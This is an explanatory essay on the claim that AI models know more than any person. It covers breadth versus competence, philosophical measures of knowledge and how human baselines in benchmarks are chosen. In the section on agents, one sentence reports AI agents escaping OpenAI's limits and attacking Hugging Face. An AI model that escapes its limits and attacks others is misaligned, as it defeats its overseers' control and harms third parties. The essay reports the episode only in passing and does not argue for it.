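# Breadth of Knowledge versus Competence in Comparing AI Systems to Individual People

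## The claim that AI models know more than any person

Large language models are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single model can answer questions about tax law, Byzantine history and organic chemistry in one conversation, so researchers, company heads and journalists often say that such models know more than any person. People use this claim to predict what AI will soon be able to do and to argue about how strictly governments should control it.

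The best-known version of this claim comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In the days after he announced his resignation from Google in May 2023, Hinton gave interviews, many of them about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). At a conference the same week, he put the figure at a thousand times as much, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He told the BBC, without giving a figure, that chatbots can "know so much more than any one person" (Fortune, 2023). Later that year he told Scott Pelley of the CBS programme 60 Minutes that a chatbot "knows far more than you do" (reproduced in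 Digital Scholarship).

Hinton gave no method for either number and probably meant both loosely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* of "essentially zero effort to press him on any of his alleged facts".

Hinton thought models could know so much partly because they can take in far more text than anyone could read, and partly because copies of a model can share what they learn. In an interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he described a thousand identical copies of one model, each reading a different part of the internet. Each copy works out how its connections should change in light of what it has read. All the copies then adopt the average of those changes, so each gains from what the others read. A physicist who has learned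 quantum mechanics, by contrast, must teach it to the next person slowly. Hinton also argued that models may have a better way of learning than brains do, because they hold so much knowledge in far fewer connections.

In the 2023 BBC interview, Hinton put GPT-4 well ahead of a person in general knowledge but behind in reasoning. At the conference where he spoke of AI having a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, he also gave GPT-4 an IQ of 80 to 90, according to AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi*. Two years later he told Stewart that the models were "not very good experts at everything", and that a friend who knows a subject well is probably a bit better at it. He also told CBS that he trusted GPT-4 more than he should, according to Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI’s GPT-4 chatbot* (2025).

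His more recent statements are stronger. In the spring of 2026 he expected AI to surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade and to become "much more intelligent than us", Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. By November he thought that in mathematics it was already smarter than almost all mathematicians. He said so on the American television programme Firing Line, in an interview that 观察者网 published in Chinese as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026).

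The heads of AI companies tend to talk about what models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called ChatGPT "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote of a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in January 2026 thought models might be six to twelve months from doing everything software engineers do. Diagnosis and software engineering are kinds of work, but people can easily mistake these statements for the same claim as Hinton's when they hear them together.

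Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, collects several of these statements in her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) and disputes what people infer from them. The title refers to the uneven abilities of models, which solve advanced mathematics problems but sometimes fail elementary ones. They summarise real books accurately and have also produced equally confident summaries of books that do not exist. Mitchell thinks researchers do not yet have adequate ways of measuring what happens inside these systems. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she calls them a form of "alien intelligence".

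### How a model comes to know anything

A language model is a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain, that learns to predict the next word of a text. Mitchell gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model assigns a high probability to "deserved" or "expected" as the next word and a very low one to "grapes".

The network contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which set how strongly each simulated neuron affects others. They start out random. During training, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and a separate program checks how much probability went to the word the writer actually used. That program then works out, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase or decrease would have made the right word more likely, and changes them all accordingly.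 This repeats through an enormous body of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. Nobody typed facts into it. Whatever it could recall about the Peace of Westphalia was in the same parameters that gave it its grammar, and nobody could simply look it up as in an encyclopedia.

The training text consists of web pages, books, transcripts of videos and any other text the developers can get. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would finish about 130 million words in a year and would need more than two thousand years to read the several hundred billion words used to train GPT-3.

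To turn a model that predicts text into a useful chatbot, companies train it further on conversations, instructions and computer code. They also pay people to compare the model's answers and pick the better ones, and then train the model on those.

Researchers mostly measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions or tasks. The score is usually the share that the system gets right. GSM8K, a popular benchmark, has more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. Most comparisons between models and people rely on such scores, and Mitchell gives reasons to be careful with them. Test questions can leak into the training text. On one programming benchmark, GPT-4 did very well on problems published before 2021, when its training text ended, and much worse on later ones. People who write exams for humans also assume that no candidate has memorised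 a large part of the internet. A bar exam mark may therefore predict how a law graduate will do in practice much better than it predicts how a model will do.

An agent is a language model inside software that lets it act. It can search the web, run programs or edit files, use the results to choose its next step, and repeat this until it finishes the job or stops. An agent that knows how hackers break into networks may be able to carry out a break-in, while a chatbot with the same knowledge can only describe one. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an episode in which AI agents that escaped OpenAI's limits attacked the company Hugging Face.

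### Five things to keep apart

People use "knows more" to cover abilities that need not go together. The example of a cook can help distinguish them.

Knowledge breadth is how many fields and facts a person or system can answer questions about correctly. A man who has read every cookbook in the library has broad knowledge of food, and can say at what temperature sugar caramelises and where the croissant came from.

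Competence is the ability to do a kind of task well, rather than to state facts about it. For the cook, this means being able to make an omelette that people want to eat. His performance is what he does on a given occasion, and it may fall short of his competence, as when a good cook has a fever and burns the eggs.

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Suppose a cook tells a guest with a nut allergy that he is 90% sure a sauce contains no nuts. If he is well calibrated, he is right about nine out of ten times when he says "90% sure".

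Reliability is how consistently someone succeeds when repeating the same or a similar task. For example, one restaurant's soufflé might rise every Friday, while another's is superb three weeks out of four and collapses on the fourth. A customer who visits only once might never discover the difference.

Autonomous task competence is the ability to complete a whole piece of work without human help along the way. For example, if you give a cook a date and a budget for a wedding dinner for eighty, a competent one can plan the menu, find a new supplier when the fish doesn't arrive, and serve everything hot without calling you to ask what to do.

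### Two arguments

Much of the public disagreement about the claim comes down to two lines of reasoning. Few people would sign either of them in so bare a form, but written out they show where the disagreement lies. Call the first the argument from breadth:

- B1. AI models know more than any person.
- B2. Whoever knows more can do more.
- B3. So AI models can do more than any person.
- B4. So governments should regulate AI models, and forecasters should make their predictions, on the footing that the models can do more than any person.

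Hinton's reasoning is more careful than this. He relies on how fast models learn and how easily they share what they learn, as well as on how much they know. He bases his case for regulation on what AI systems will be able to do once they are far more intelligent than people. In the interview that 观察者网 translated, he asks ordinary readers to take that threat seriously and demand regulation. In October 2026, he and about 400 other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. But in 2023, newspaper readers saw the figure of "hundreds of times more" alongside the warning that machines would soon be smarter than people, and B2 is the obvious way to get from the figure to the warning.

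People who build and study AI models disagree about whether stored knowledge holds the models back. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, thinks it can, because models rely on it and then do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would prefer a "cognitive core" that reasons well and remembers less. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he does not believe knowledge tends to get in the way. He thinks a version of himself that was just as clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb".

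Another doubt about B2 is that a task can require more than thought. Mukunda (2026) gives the example of the atomic bomb in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Mukunda is writing about intelligence, but the example also applies to knowledge, because people who know how to build a bomb still need the material to build it.

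The opposite line of reasoning, the argument from failure, is shorter:

- F1. AI models fail at things that any person can do.
- F2. Whatever fails at such things does not really know.
- F3. So the claim that AI models know more than any person is empty.

Mitchell gives the kind of example people have in mind for F1. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190 with or without that detail. Yet in 2025, every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

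Hinton has described F2 and rejected it. In Toronto in June 2025, he said that whenever AI gets something wrong, people want to conclude that it did not understand the question (The Canadian Press, 2025). He thinks models make mistakes on complicated problems much as people do. Marcus comes closer to accepting F2. He calls the models "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of real beings, and has cited with approval Pope Leo XIV's saying that true comprehension comes from experience, not from approximating text. Mitchell stops short of F3. She concludes from the strange errors that if models have any internal picture of the world, it is not like ours, which leaves open how much they know.

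B2 and F2 both depend on the assumption that knowledge and ability go together. Anyone who accepts B2 reasons from knowledge to ability, and anyone who accepts F2 reasons from a lack of ability to a lack of knowledge. If a model can have knowledge without the matching ability, then it might know more than any person and still be unable to do some of what a child can do, and B1 and F1 would both be true.

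There are four premises to test. Testing B1 requires a way to compare what two knowers know and a decision about who "any person" is, since a model might know more cardiology than the average adult but less than a cardiologist. B2 requires evidence on whether models that can answer questions about a kind of work can also do that work reliably and without help. F1 has to be checked against the models of late 2026, because the kiwi results are already old for this field. Testing F2 means finding out whether people who plainly know a subject also fail at easy things within it, and whether models fail in the same way.

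The step from B3 to B4 also needs testing, because even if models could do more than any person, a comparison with a person might not be the right basis for a law or a forecast. The Yale Review essay notes that some scholars would rather compare a language model with a library or a printing press, a technology that gives people access to what others have worked out. Regulators who see AI that way might treat its uses like new medical devices or car designs. Those who picture an agent that could go rogue will want something stricter, such as limits on the computing power that companies may use for training.

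## What it means for one knower to know more than another

Almost everyone knows more than they did at the age of ten. In *The Measure of Knowledge*, the philosopher Nick Treanor (2013) starts from this truism and argues that nobody understands what makes it true. Even if philosophers had agreed that knowledge is, say, true belief with a good justification, they would still have to explain what it is to have more of it.

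An account of what it means for one knower to know more than another need not say how much each knows. One stone is harder than another if it can scratch the other but the other cannot scratch it, so a geologist could rank stones by hardness without assigning each an amount of hardness. Treanor asks only for a ranking of this kind, but Hinton's claim of "hundreds of times more" also requires amounts.

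### Counting beliefs and truths

The natural answer is that whoever has more justified true beliefs knows more. Someone with 235,465,443 of them would know more than someone with 157,452,343.

On some theories of the mind, though, everyone has infinitely many beliefs. A woman who believes that fewer than ten people are in the room perhaps also believes that fewer than eleven are, fewer than twelve, and so on without end. Mathematicians compare infinite collections by pairing off their members. The even numbers pair off with the whole numbers (2 with 1, 4 with 2, 6 with 3), so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Two people with endless lists of beliefs would likewise have equally many, whatever either had studied.

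Treanor argues that counting the truths someone lacks fails to measure ignorance, even if people can hold only finitely many beliefs. There are infinitely many truths, and taking a finite number away from an infinite number leaves as many as before. An adult would therefore be ignorant of exactly as many truths as at age ten, yet adults are obviously less ignorant than they were then. He makes the same point about knowledge by imagining one being who knows exactly the truths you didn't know at ten and another who knows exactly the truths you don't know now. The first being knows more than the second, although both know equally many truths.

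Even if Ann and Ben each know infinitely many things, Ann knows more if she knows everything Ben knows and something else besides. But such cases are too rare to help much, because people forget things. Most adults, for example, no longer know everything they knew as children, and could not pass a test on their childhood classroom.

It is also unclear what to count as one belief. Treanor quotes the philosopher Michael Williams, who asks whether, in believing that his dog is in the garden, he also believes that it is not in the house and not in Siberia, or whether these are part of the first belief. Williams compares this to asking how many drops of water there are in a bucket. Beliefs also involve one another. Nobody could believe only that there is milk in the refrigerator, because that belief requires some grasp of milk, refrigerators and how one thing can be inside another. Treanor suspects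 that belief is more like a quantity of stuff than a collection of items, and that sentences divide it into portions, though he does not claim to have proved this.

He thinks that even if truths came in countable units, the units would differ in size. Smith travels the world and learns everything in the Encyclopedia Britannica. Jones has spent his whole life in a windowless room with a tape measure, which he has pulled out millions of times, remembering each reading. Jones has learned at least as many truths about his tape measure as Smith has about subjects like galaxies and photosynthesis, yet Jones has learned almost nothing.

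In a later paper, *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor considers other units for measuring how much truth a text contains. Counting sentences does not work. The Encyclopedia Britannica contains more truth than a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle in Scotland, and it still would if a publisher printed it as one enormous sentence. Bertrand Russell and others once hoped to break ordinary sentences down into atomic ones, each stating a single simple fact, which would be better units to count. Treanor replies that the meanings of ordinary words do not contain enough detail for this. The pamphlet describes the castle as sandstone, but the meaning of "sandstone" does not include the full truth about what sandstone is.

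Treanor also considers, but rejects, measuring what people know by what they can do once they have learned it. He argues that abilities are as hard to count as truths, and that it is more plausible that knowing more helps people do more than that it consists in being able to do more. The measure would make B2, the premise that whoever knows more can do more, true by definition. B2 would then be useless, because nobody could establish that a model knows more without first finding out what it can do. On his view, ability depends on more than knowledge, so B2 needs evidence.

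### Distance and likeness

If some truths are bigger than others, a measure of knowledge has to reflect that. Treanor's next candidate uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A world where you wore different socks today is close to the actual one, and a world without electrons is very distant. A person's knowledge rules out some worlds and leaves others open. On this account, one person knows more than another if the most distant world left open by the first person's knowledge is closer to the actual world than the most distant one left open by the second's.

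Two people might know exactly the same things until one learns that the number of threads in Treanor's shirt is even and the other learns that there are electrons. The most distant open world then moves much closer for the second person but only slightly closer for the first, because an odd number of threads would have made little difference to anything.

The account fails for mathematics. A theorem is true in every possible world, so a student who learns one rules out no worlds and has learned nothing on this measure. Someone who knew all the facts about the smallest particles would also gain nothing from learning chemistry or biology, since the chemical and biological facts are the same in every world where the particles are the same. And nobody has explained well what the distance between worlds is. Philosophers usually describe it as a weighted kind of similarity, but they understand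 that similarity no better than they understand the distance.

Treanor therefore appeals to similarity directly. One person knows more than another if the world as she knows it to be is more like the world as it is. Her picture can resemble the world without being complete, just as a portrait of Genghis Khan can resemble him without showing the year of his birth. Learning a theorem can fill in part of the picture even though the theorem rules out no possible worlds. Jones's picture stays almost blank however often he uses the tape.

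The account also applies to knowledge of a single subject. *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error* (Treanor, 2019) describes two men who know equally many truths about Edinburgh. Charlie knows that it is the capital of Scotland, grew up around a castle and has about 500,000 residents. Zachary knows that Genghis Khan never visited it, that it would not fit on the head of a pin and that it is not identical to the number 5. For all Zachary knows, Edinburgh could be the Andromeda Galaxy, whereas anything Charlie could mistake for Edinburgh would have to be a lot like it.

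Treanor admits that he explains knowing more in terms of similarity, which philosophers do not understand well either. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two. To call two things alike, we have to decide which shared properties are important, and that changes with our interests. If Goodman is right, how much someone knows depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Treanor hopes to avoid this by saying that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of anyone's interests. Even in a world without people, electrons would resemble one another in a way that things grouped as "negatively charged or a citrus fruit" would not. He offers this as a reason for optimism and leaves the full argument for another time.

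Treanor uses his account to explain why nobody thinks it worthwhile to learn trivial truths, such as the distances between grains of sand in the Sahara. He argues that learning them gains us very little truth. Many philosophers have instead concluded that inquiry must aim at something besides truth, such as understanding. Treanor compares them to someone who argues that gold miners are not after gold because they prefer a great vein to dust, when miners prefer the vein because there is more gold in it.

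This works well for facts about sand, but it is less convincing for a fact like the name of a neighbour's new baby. The name adds very little to anyone's picture of the universe, yet most people on the street would rather know it than the boiling point of xenon. Either such facts are small and people value them for other reasons, or the size of a truth depends on people's interests.

### Counting answers to a question

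In *Knowing more (about questions)*, Habgood-Coote (2022) returns to counting but counts something else. He finds a sentence like "Dorcas knows more than Xenia" fishy because it prompts the listener to ask "about what?" When such a sentence sounds complete, the conversation has usually supplied the subject. If two friends are discussing how to train for a marathon and one says Lizzie knows more than Rich, she means that Lizzie knows more about marathon training.

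The philosopher Berit Brogaard (2015) similarly observes in *Ignorance and Incompetence* that, in English, nobody can know "a lot" or "a little" that Mary came to the party, but people can be more or less knowledgeable about a subject. She classes "knowledgeable" with words like "tiny", whose standards vary with context. A 100-square-metre apartment is not tiny by New York standards, but a millionaire who has spent the week touring much larger ones may truthfully call it tiny.

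On Habgood-Coote's account, a question has a set of complete answers. Each one settles the whole question, and at most one can be true. One person knows more about the question than another if her knowledge rules out more of these answers.

Suppose a town has a bakery, a pharmacy and a post office, and the question is which of them opened this morning. Each shop either opened or did not, so there are eight complete answers. Ann saw that the bakery and the pharmacy were open. That rules out six answers and leaves two, which differ only in whether the post office opened. Ben saw none of the shops, but he knows that the pharmacy opens only if the post office does. He can rule out only the two answers in which the pharmacy opened and the post office did not. Ann knows more about the question than Ben because she can rule out more answers. If they talk, they can work out that all three shops opened.

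A person's ignorance is then the number of answers still open to them, which is two for Ann and six for Ben. Because the list of answers is finite, learning something reduces ignorance, so Treanor's argument from ignorance does not apply. Facts can also differ in size. The fact that the bakery opened rules out four answers, twice as many as Ben's rule about the pharmacy. Zachary also scores poorly on this measure, since people who ask about Edinburgh do not usually leave open that it might be a number. Jones, however, counts as knowing far more than Smith about what the tape measure read on each pull. That seems right, and Smith may still know more about nearly everything else.

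Habgood-Coote discusses several cases that are difficult for his method. Some questions, such as which points in space have an electron at them, have infinitely many complete answers, so he counts simpler answers instead. "The people who came to the party" is a true but useless answer to who came, so he relies on context to determine whether an answer must give names or faces. Counting also treats all wrong answers alike. Someone who knows that the number of planets is 7, 8 or 9 has ruled out as many answers as someone who knows that it is 9, 100 or 972, but the first person seems to know more.

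The method's biggest limitation is that it can compare how much people know about a particular subject, but not who knows more overall. Habgood-Coote does not mind this, since he can see why someone would care who knows more about plumbing, but not why anyone would care who knows more, all things considered. But B1, the premise that AI models know more than any person, is an overall comparison, and many people care about it a great deal. Habgood-Coote's warning about politicians suggests a reason to be suspicious of such comparisons. Politicians sometimes use expertise in one field to present themselves as knowing more in general, although knowing more about economics does not entail knowing more about what justice demands.

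### The library and the town

A woman who has lived all her life in one small town knows who is ill there, which two brothers no longer speak, and that the bakery opened late this morning because the oven broke. None of this is in any library. A system that had read every book in every library would not know it, but would know many things she does not, so it is not obvious which of them knows more.

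The system and the person each know things the other doesn't, so we can't rank them by checking whether one knows everything the other does. On Treanor's account, the system knows more. He discusses a similar case, in which brain damage wipes out everything he knows except what he knows about his hometown and its people. He thinks his reader would then quite clearly know more than he did.

Treanor doubts that two people's knowledge can be incomparable, meaning that neither knows more and they do not know equally much. Most people have no idea whether a topologist or a set theorist knows more mathematics, but he thinks this is because they have heard too little about the two. A set theorist obviously knows more about set theory than a layman knows about topology, so a difference of subject does not by itself prevent comparison. He also rejects as unintelligible the idea that states of knowledge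 could become incomparable as they get closer in amount.

Someone who believes in incomparability can instead say that knowledge has many dimensions, that one person clearly knows more when he is far ahead on most of them, and that in closer cases there may be no answer. Treanor's examples are all lopsided, so they do not count against this view. The case of the library and the town also looks lopsided, but only if the town is a small part of what there is to know. On Treanor's account, whether it is depends on the natural properties he hopes for.

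Habgood-Coote mentions that one could compare knowledge of different subjects by joining the questions into one. Suppose we ask three yes-or-no questions about the town this morning and ten about history. Together they have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible complete answers. The resident can answer only the three about the town, which leaves 1,024 possibilities open. The system can answer only the ten about history, which leaves 8 open, so it knows more by this measure. But if we ask ten questions about the town and three about history, the resident knows more by the same margin. The result of any test of general knowledge likewise depends on which questions are chosen.

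Saying that one knower knows several "times as much" as another means little without a unit. In the same example, with ten history questions on the list, the system settles more than three times as many questions as the resident but rules out only 1.14 times as many answers. Habgood-Coote is unsure whether each answer ruled out adds an equal amount of knowledge. Bits, which measure information in yes-or-no choices, would give a definite ratio, but only for a chosen body of facts.

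### Whether a book or a model knows anything

The Encyclopedia Britannica contains more true statements than a pamphlet about a castle, but nobody would seriously say it knows more. Perhaps a language model also contains knowledge without knowing anything.

Murray Shanahan (2022) defends this view in *Talking About Large Language Models*. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then gets the same answer from a simple chatbot. It would be natural for her to say that both of them knew, but Shanahan thinks this is literally true only of Bob. Bob understands that Alice wants to find something out, and he could look at a map or ask a friend if she doubted him. The model inside the chatbot works out which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is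 not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan does accept that a model stores or contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

He distinguishes the bare model from the whole system that people talk to. He thinks it is a category mistake to say that the bare model has beliefs. Saying that the whole system has beliefs at least makes sense, but it is false of a simple chatbot, which cannot check its words against the world. He does not rule out that some richer system could have beliefs. That possibility matters more now than it did in 2022, because an agent can run a program and see whether it works. A web search mostly returns more text, though, so it is debatable how much contact with the world searching gives an agent.

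The psychologist Alison Gopnik is among the scholars who prefer to compare AI models to a library. In a 2022 newspaper essay, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), she wrote that asking whether GPT-3 knows about the world makes no more sense than asking whether a university library is intelligent. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put models in the same family as print, markets and library catalogs. In their view, models make things up because they have "no conception of truth and falsity". They accept that a model, unlike a catalog, can also reorganise what it has taken in.

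The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance supports the other side. We take this stance when we explain a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims. Shanahan regards this as harmless as long as everyone understands it as shorthand. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) uses the idea to argue that language models can understand. We can predict what a chainsaw will do from its shape and function, but with a machine that converses well, we may be able to predict far more by attributing beliefs to it. Anyone who thinks that having beliefs is just being predictable in this way can say that such a machine knows things.

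Other researchers look specifically for evidence of belief. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats belief as a degree of confidence. It reports that models were confident when given relevant evidence and much less confident when given irrelevant evidence, though their confidence did not always follow the rules of probability. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a stricter proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, who ask whether a model's supposed beliefs are accurate, fit together, hold up across different subjects and affect what it does. They would not rely on a model's single statement about itself.

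We can also judge a system's answers without considering whether the system has a mind. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs but still evaluates their outputs as claims to knowledge. If a chatbot without access to tracking data tells a customer that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, it has made an unjustified claim whether or not it believes anything.

Even if Shanahan is right, we could still ask whether a model gives correct answers to more questions than any person can, so the claim that it "knows more" would not be empty, contrary to F3. He also doesn't support F2, the premise that whatever fails at easy things does not really know. His chatbot gets Burundi right, and his reason for denying that it knows is a different one. His view is a bigger problem for the argument from breadth. Nobody thinks that a library can do more than a surgeon because it contains more medicine.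 If models know things only in the sense that libraries do, B1 may be true, but B2 is plausible only for knowers like Bob.

### Readings that can be true or false

In the strictest sense, a model knows more than a person if it knows everything she knows and something else. No model knows more than any living person in this sense, because each of us knows things that nobody has written down, such as what we dreamed last night.

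"Knows more about Byzantine tax law" is also definite once the context makes clear which questions matter and how detailed the answers should be. A model could know more than the resident about Byzantine tax law and less about the bakery.

On a third reading, one knower knows more than another if it correctly answers more questions from a fixed list. This reading is the closest to knowledge breadth, and it does not require the model to have beliefs. The result applies beyond the list only as far as the list is a fair sample of what there is to know.

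Saying that Smith knows more than Jones, without using any list, probably makes sense when the gap is enormous. But nobody can calculate such a comparison, and it gives no meaning to "a thousand times as much".

"Any person" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the fields in which the model knows more than a given person outnumber those in which the person knows more, whoever that person is. Or it could mean that the model knows more than everyone in every field, including the specialists. One cardiologist who knows more than the model about the heart is enough to refute the second claim, even if she knows less than the model about almost everything else.

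## Which people the model is compared with

In a hypothetical case, all knowledge is divided into 100 fields, each with its own test and specialist. A model answers 60% of the questions correctly in every field. Each specialist answers 90% correctly in one field and 10% in each of the other 99, for an average of 10.8%, because (90 + 99 × 10) / 100 = 10.8. Over all the tests, the model therefore gives more than five times as many right answers as any specialist, but the specialist in each field outscores it there by 30 percentage points.

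The claim that this model knows more than any person is therefore true of its total knowledge but false in every field, so the argument from breadth supports at most a conclusion about totals. A government that worries about a model helping someone design a virus needs to know how it compares with virologists, and the model's knowledge of opera and tax law is irrelevant to that comparison.

The total also matters less to people whose questions mostly come from one field. A specialist matches the model's score once 62.5% of the questions are about her own field, since 0.625 × 90 + 0.375 × 10 = 60. Most cardiologists probably spend more than that share of the working day on cardiology, so although the model would outscore a cardiologist on a general knowledge quiz, it would be a poor substitute for one at work.

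Breadth helps more when one problem draws on several fields. Suppose a problem requires a right answer in each of five fields, and success in one doesn't affect the chances in another. The model solves it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A specialist in one of the five fields, working alone, does far worse, solving it about once in 11,000 attempts. But five specialists who each handle their own part do far better than the model, solving it 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

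### Six kinds of human baseline

A human baseline consists of the people researchers compare a system with and the conditions those people work under. The median adult is usually the easiest to beat. A well-educated adult is somewhat harder, followed by an expert, who has the skill in question and uses it regularly, and then the best living expert. The baseline can also be a team, which can divide up the work, or a whole profession, which has the combined knowledge of its members.

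In the example, the median person scores 10% on any one test, the best expert scores 90%, and the 100 specialists together score 90% on all of them. The same model is far ahead or far behind depending on which of these a researcher compares it with.

AI companies often don't say which people they mean when they compare AI with humans. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares company definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common term for AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. OpenAI wants systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google wants AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" could mean the best human, a random one or an average one, and that some people seem to mean all of humanity. They also note that Google's search engine has been better than any individual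 at recalling facts for at least a decade, and nobody has called it AGI.

There is a good case for including teams in the comparison. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, attribute human achievement to "communities of knowledge", in which people rely on an enormous amount of knowledge that others have worked out and that they mostly lack themselves. For example, a cardiologist who is unsure about a scan asks a radiologist. Comparing a model with the cardiologist alone leaves out one of the main ways people cope with knowing so little.

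### Search, time, tools and pay

Even with the same people, the result depends on which resources they may use and how long they have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison by Nori and colleagues in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. A doctor with a baffling patient would normally do both, so the 20% is a poor estimate of how often such patients get the right diagnosis.

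Whether AI systems outscore human experts can depend on how much time both are given. Margondai and colleagues report that on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old, but anyone who had seen only one of the two results would have badly misjudged them.

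Tools complicate the comparison for both the system and the people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, point out that a test of memory for historical events measures how well a system searches if it can use the internet. They recommend giving the people in a comparison at least the same tools as the system. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, think the tools people should have may depend on the task. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern driver assistance than with one who doesn't, because most people would otherwise be driving with it.

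How participants are paid matters because it affects how hard they try. Someone paid a fixed fee for an online session earns nothing extra by thinking longer about a hard question, but a bonus for each right answer gives them a reason to. Researchers who recruit online often add attention checks for this reason, and discard the results of people who just click through.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing conditions can affect people's scores. They tested 153 people on 960 questions about images, drawn from ten benchmarks. Some images appeared for 80 milliseconds, and others stayed until the participant moved on. The question came either before or after the image. In the online sessions, people got 67% right when they glimpsed the image briefly and then saw the question, and 81% when they saw the question first and could look for as long as they liked.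 On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of the 20 models given the same test, 13 scored higher than people did with a brief glimpse, but only six scored higher than people did with unlimited time.

Giving people only 80 milliseconds does not make for a fair comparison, so the 13 is an extreme figure. But even in the better conditions, participants were limited because they could not zoom in. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored 61% at best, while the human score published with the benchmark was 99%. The two scores are only roughly comparable, since the published one covers the whole benchmark in its original format.

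### What reviews of human baselines have found

Most readers of a benchmark paper could not correct for such differences, because the paper leaves out the details. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one mentioned the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original researchers may well have been careful, but readers cannot tell from the papers.

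*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 146 papers compared the models' results with human performance and 305 did not.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticised researchers' claims that their systems were already superhuman at understanding language. It found flaws in the tests that favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair, and concluded that there was no real evidence for the claims. It also admitted that, without better tests, nobody could show that people were still ahead. Models have improved enormously since then, but a bad comparison is still uninformative however good the model is.

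Kang and colleagues recommend that researchers give people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring, and publish the conditions. In their study, people scored 16 to 21 points lower just from having to choose between all the original answers instead of two. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. Under it, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why.

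### Where the leading frameworks set the bar

The Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, rank systems by the share of people they outperform. The lowest rating, "Emerging", is for systems that are about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system is at or above the 50th percentile, meaning it does at least as well as half of the comparison group. An "Expert" system is at or above the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one (originally "Virtuoso") is at or above the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. An AI gets one of these ratings as a general system only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks.

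The percentiles count only adults who have the skill. For English writing, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. The model that scores 60% in each of 100 fields would be Exceptional if everyone counted, but under this rule it is Emerging. It outscores 99 of the 100 people in every field, but the only person who has the skill is the specialist, who outscores the model.

Burnell and colleagues propose a much broader comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. They would rank a system against this sample separately on each of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. They warn that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. They mention a stronger test, that the system should equal or beat the best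 person in the sample, though this is still a much weaker standard than beating every person. The best score is also hard to estimate precisely, and it tends to rise with sample size because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

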